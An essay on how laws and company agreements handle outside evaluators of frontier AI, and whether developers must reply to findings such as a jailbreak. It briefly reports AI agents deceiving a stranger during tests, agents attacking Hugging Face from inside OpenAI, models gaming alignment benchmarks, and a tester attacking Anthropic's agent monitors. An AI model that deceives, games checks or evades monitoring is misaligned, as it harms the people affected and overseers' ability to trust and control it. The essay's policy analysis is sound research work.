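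*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the code as requiring signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Companies are exempt in some cases, for instance when they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and they may not retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. If the university group were among these evaluators, it would have to follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, but the company normally couldn't use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks.

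The code requires the company to update its risk report to the EU's AI Office when it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A reliable jailbreak for biological weapons would probably meet that test, and the company would then have to reduce the risk or restrict the model. A jailbreak that worked one time in fifty might not, and the company makes the first judgement about whether it does. The code doesn't require the company to reply to the university group, which might never learn the result because the report goes to officials and the public gets at most a summary.

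The group could also take its finding to the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a formal alert about a model. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself, and order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Among these laws, this is the only way an outsider's finding can lead to a compulsory fix, and it depends on both the panel and the Commission choosing to act. The Belfer researchers found only one case of binding government action, so neither body has much experience to draw on.

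### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law might not cover a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier models by ability.

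These developers must publish a safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must report how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also follow their own frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promised in its framework to answer every serious outside report within a month, California could enforce that promise. However, SaferAI found very few such commitments in the frameworks it graded, and the law gives companies a reason not to add them, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

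Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The university group's jailbreak probably isn't one, because most of the definition covers events in which someone has died or been injured. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Mythos 5 agent that invented identities during AISI's tests deceived a stranger, not Anthropic, so it wouldn't obviously qualify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI are more likely to qualify.

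Members of the public can report incidents to the emergency office too. The office doesn't have to release the reports, and its annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymous totals. A company could therefore respond fully to an incident under SB 53 without the case appearing in a count like the Belfer study's.

SB 53 requires a reply only to employees. A large developer must let staff who work on safety risks report a serious danger anonymously, and must then give the person who reported it monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done. A METR evaluator working alongside Anthropic's staff who discovered the same danger would have no right to these updates, because the evaluator is employed by METR.

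New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline should help officials after an accident, but it doesn't help a tester who has found a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

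Illinois goes further on verification. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own procedure for handling outside reports, but wouldn't necessarily check whether a jailbreak still worked. The developer also picks the auditor, an arrangement that produced unreliable reports in Gujarat.

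State rules may not last. In December 2025, a presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government relies on AI companies' cooperation. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which the president signed on 2 June 2026, concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It told officials to develop a classified test of those abilities within 60 days, and it has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

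A developer doesn't have to join or to change a model that alarms the testers. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". None of this helps the university group, because its finding is about biology.

The order provides for repairs more carefully for ordinary software than for AI models. It sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and decide which patches should come first. A similar clearinghouse for flaws in AI models could pass one jailbreak report to every affected developer. Longpre and colleagues found that existing reporting systems don't normally do this.

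Older federal agreements also focused on access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord when explaining their new arrangements.

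### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto them. This is an improvement for METR, whose reviewers assessed Anthropic's August risk report under terms that allowed a veto. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

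An early test of these terms came three weeks later, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

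METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

The report's subject may explain much of the redaction. Details of how a company speeds up its research are about the most valuable secrets it has, and it might redact much less from a report on a jailbreak. But a company can always find something confidential in a detailed account of its systems, so the right to describe redactions will matter in most of these reports.

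### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

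The agreements differ. The table combines the assessors' announcements with passages from OpenAI's post quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Size or length | Notable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | May not publish results about internal-only models |
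| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

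Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, gives the clearest account of its contract in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can see the models' raw reasoning and selected tests and records from training. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person on the team. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

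The ban on publishing results about internal models is the term most likely to keep an important finding from the public. Apollo Research and others want embedded evaluators largely because a model can be dangerous before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If Transluce found such a danger, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the full report, but the public version would omit the finding. The committee could press OpenAI to act, but outsiders wouldn't know about the danger.

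Apollo's rule on attestation is easier to defend. An engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, and employees would probably talk less freely if evaluators could publish whatever they heard. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to attest to a statement and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

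### What evaluators and researchers have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting out its minimum conditions on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. The Forum calls for editorial control, pay that doesn't depend on findings, and companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. It wants evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. It also wants companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators to have funding that would continue after such conclusions. The Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

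OpenAI meets the condition about several organisations, and Transluce can take a dispute to the board's committee if OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve it. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the letter allows. Transluce hopes for deeper access in a second assessment in early 2027, but the two haven't settled the details. Transluce takes no fee, so OpenAI can't punish it by withholding one, but OpenAI could decline to go ahead with the second assessment.

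None of the five conditions requires a company to respond to what an evaluator finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper co-wrote, fills that gap with a procedure:

1. Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed.
2. The developer makes a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response.
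3. The developer publishes a follow-up report that sets out which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then reports on its progress.
4. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns go to a government body if everything else has failed.

The evaluators would stay in place, so they could test whether a repair still worked months later. That would address the lack of retesting that Brundage and colleagues describe. The quarterly list of unaddressed recommendations would also give the public something like the NTSB's list of open recommendations.

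The procedure is weaker than the transport law in one respect. Under the version in the paper's summary, a developer would provide a plan for the recommendations it adopts but would not have to explain why it rejects others. Those reasons may be the more useful part of a reply, because other researchers would need them to judge a disagreement.

The next table compares the laws, agreements and proposals with the five mechanisms the Belfer study identified in other industries. A dash means that none of the terms described above covers that mechanism.

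| Rule, agreement or proposal | Access | Response | Remediation | Verification | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | For qualified evaluators | To the AI Office, not to the finder | If the risk is no longer acceptable | The Commission can test the model | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| California SB 53 | – | Monthly updates, for employees only | Only if the company's framework promises it | – | Fines |
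| New York RAISE Act | – | Incident reports to the state | – | – | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | – | Yearly audit of compliance | – |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, for the government | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Employee-like | – | – | – | METR's reports, after redaction |
| OpenAI's terms for four assessors | Limited to an agreed scope | – | – | – | Assessors' reports, after redaction |
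| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Equal to senior employees' | – | – | – | Publication and contact with the board |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Equal to comparable employees' | Published, with a named person accountable | A plan for adopted recommendations | Continuous retesting | Quarterly reports, then the board or government |

The voluntary agreements are strongest on access, which evaluators have requested for years. They don't cover response or remediation, the mechanisms that the Belfer count measures.

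### A duty to reply

A legislature could use existing legal wording to create a modest duty to reply. SB 53's monthly updates go to employees, and California could extend them to embedded evaluators and to anyone who reports a significant-risk finding under the company's published procedure. An update can be confidential, so it wouldn't have to reveal an unrepaired weakness to attackers. The EU's limit of 30 business days could then determine when the tester may publish.

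This would give the university group a private answer within a month and let it publish about two weeks later. That is quicker than the 90 days the transport law allows. If the company had refused to act, the group could report the refusal and the reasons for it.

Companies would reasonably object that a duty to reply would let anyone overwhelm them with reports. The Belfer study selected its 179 significant-risk findings through careful sorting, and a duty to reply would attract many weaker ones. The law could limit the duty to testers with some recognised standing, but that would exclude the independent researchers who most need it. Or it could let companies reject weak reports in one line and have an official body review a sample of the rejections. The second approach seems better because companies would still have to answer testers without recognised standing.

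### Access and evidence

Some critics doubt that better access will produce much that anyone could act on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and METR's work at Anthropic illustrates it. The METR team had excellent access, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

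Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this happens. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that plans to "verify" and "audit" AI companies assume more scientific understanding than exists. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to game it. She concludes that the evidence should be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. If she is right, redactions like Anthropic's make a report less credible and also slow the work that would make later reports easier to interpret.

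Evaluators with inside access can answer some questions clearly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Access seems most useful for finding specific weaknesses in monitoring and security, which are also the easiest for a company to fix and for an evaluator to retest. It is much less likely to settle whether a model is trustworthy.

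### Who sets the terms

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already answered no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but his objection about authority still applies, because Anthropic can revoke an evaluator's authority under those terms, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

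In their favor, the agreements make some kinds of interference visible. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but is still glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

Visibility probably works well against small restrictions, which a company can easily drop. It would work less well when a finding is serious enough to delay a major release, because the company might prefer bad publicity about a cancelled agreement to the delay. A law could protect evaluators from such a cancellation by making access compulsory, as it is for food and drug inspectors.

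### Ties between evaluators and companies

The Evaluator Forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, that evaluators can use to disclose their access and conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. The employment question covers only work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually also ask about past years, and PNAS goes back 48 months.

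One of the evaluators on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another contributor to METR's work helped with a report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving the company. AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a company's competitor from controlling its evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

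A tie to a developer doesn't prove that an evaluator softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman's examples don't show that anyone did. Few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and many of them have worked for a developer or have friends who do. Excluding them all might leave evaluators who are independent but miss the danger. METR also seems to have been open about the job talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own report for them.

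These replies don't justify the gaps in the standard. Asking evaluators about the previous four years and about pending job offers would take almost no effort, and an evaluator in talks with a company could skip that one assessment. Funding is harder to address because outside evaluators get it from a small set of sources. A duty to respond would help a little, because if a company had to state publicly what it disputed in each report, readers would have some evidence about whether its evaluators ever told it anything unwelcome.

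### The burden of proof

The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* raises a more basic objection, that outside testing shifts the burden of proof away from companies. If a company may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, every limit on the tester helps the company, because a shorter test or a narrower scope makes a clean result more likely without making the model any safer.

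A small example shows how little a clean result may prove. Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and that an evaluator finds the flaw in 60% of those models and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has a serious flaw despite a clean report is then

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

The test has usefully halved the risk, but if the company presents the clean report as proof of safety, people may accept a 15% risk that they would have refused if they had known about it. With less access, the evaluator might find only 20% of the flaws, which would leave a 26% risk, and the public report could look the same.

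The objection applies fully to Executive Order 14409, under which a developer doesn't have to prove anything. It applies less to the EU code, which requires a company to explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as a complement to its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and Transluce will have access to some of the safety case documentation. An evaluator who challenges the company's own argument leaves the burden of proof with the company, provided that the company can't release the model when the argument fails, but OpenAI decides for itself whether to release the model in that case.

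A duty to reply would put the burden back on the company to explain why its model was still safe to use, but only after someone had found a problem. The company would not have to explain a danger that nobody had been able to test for.
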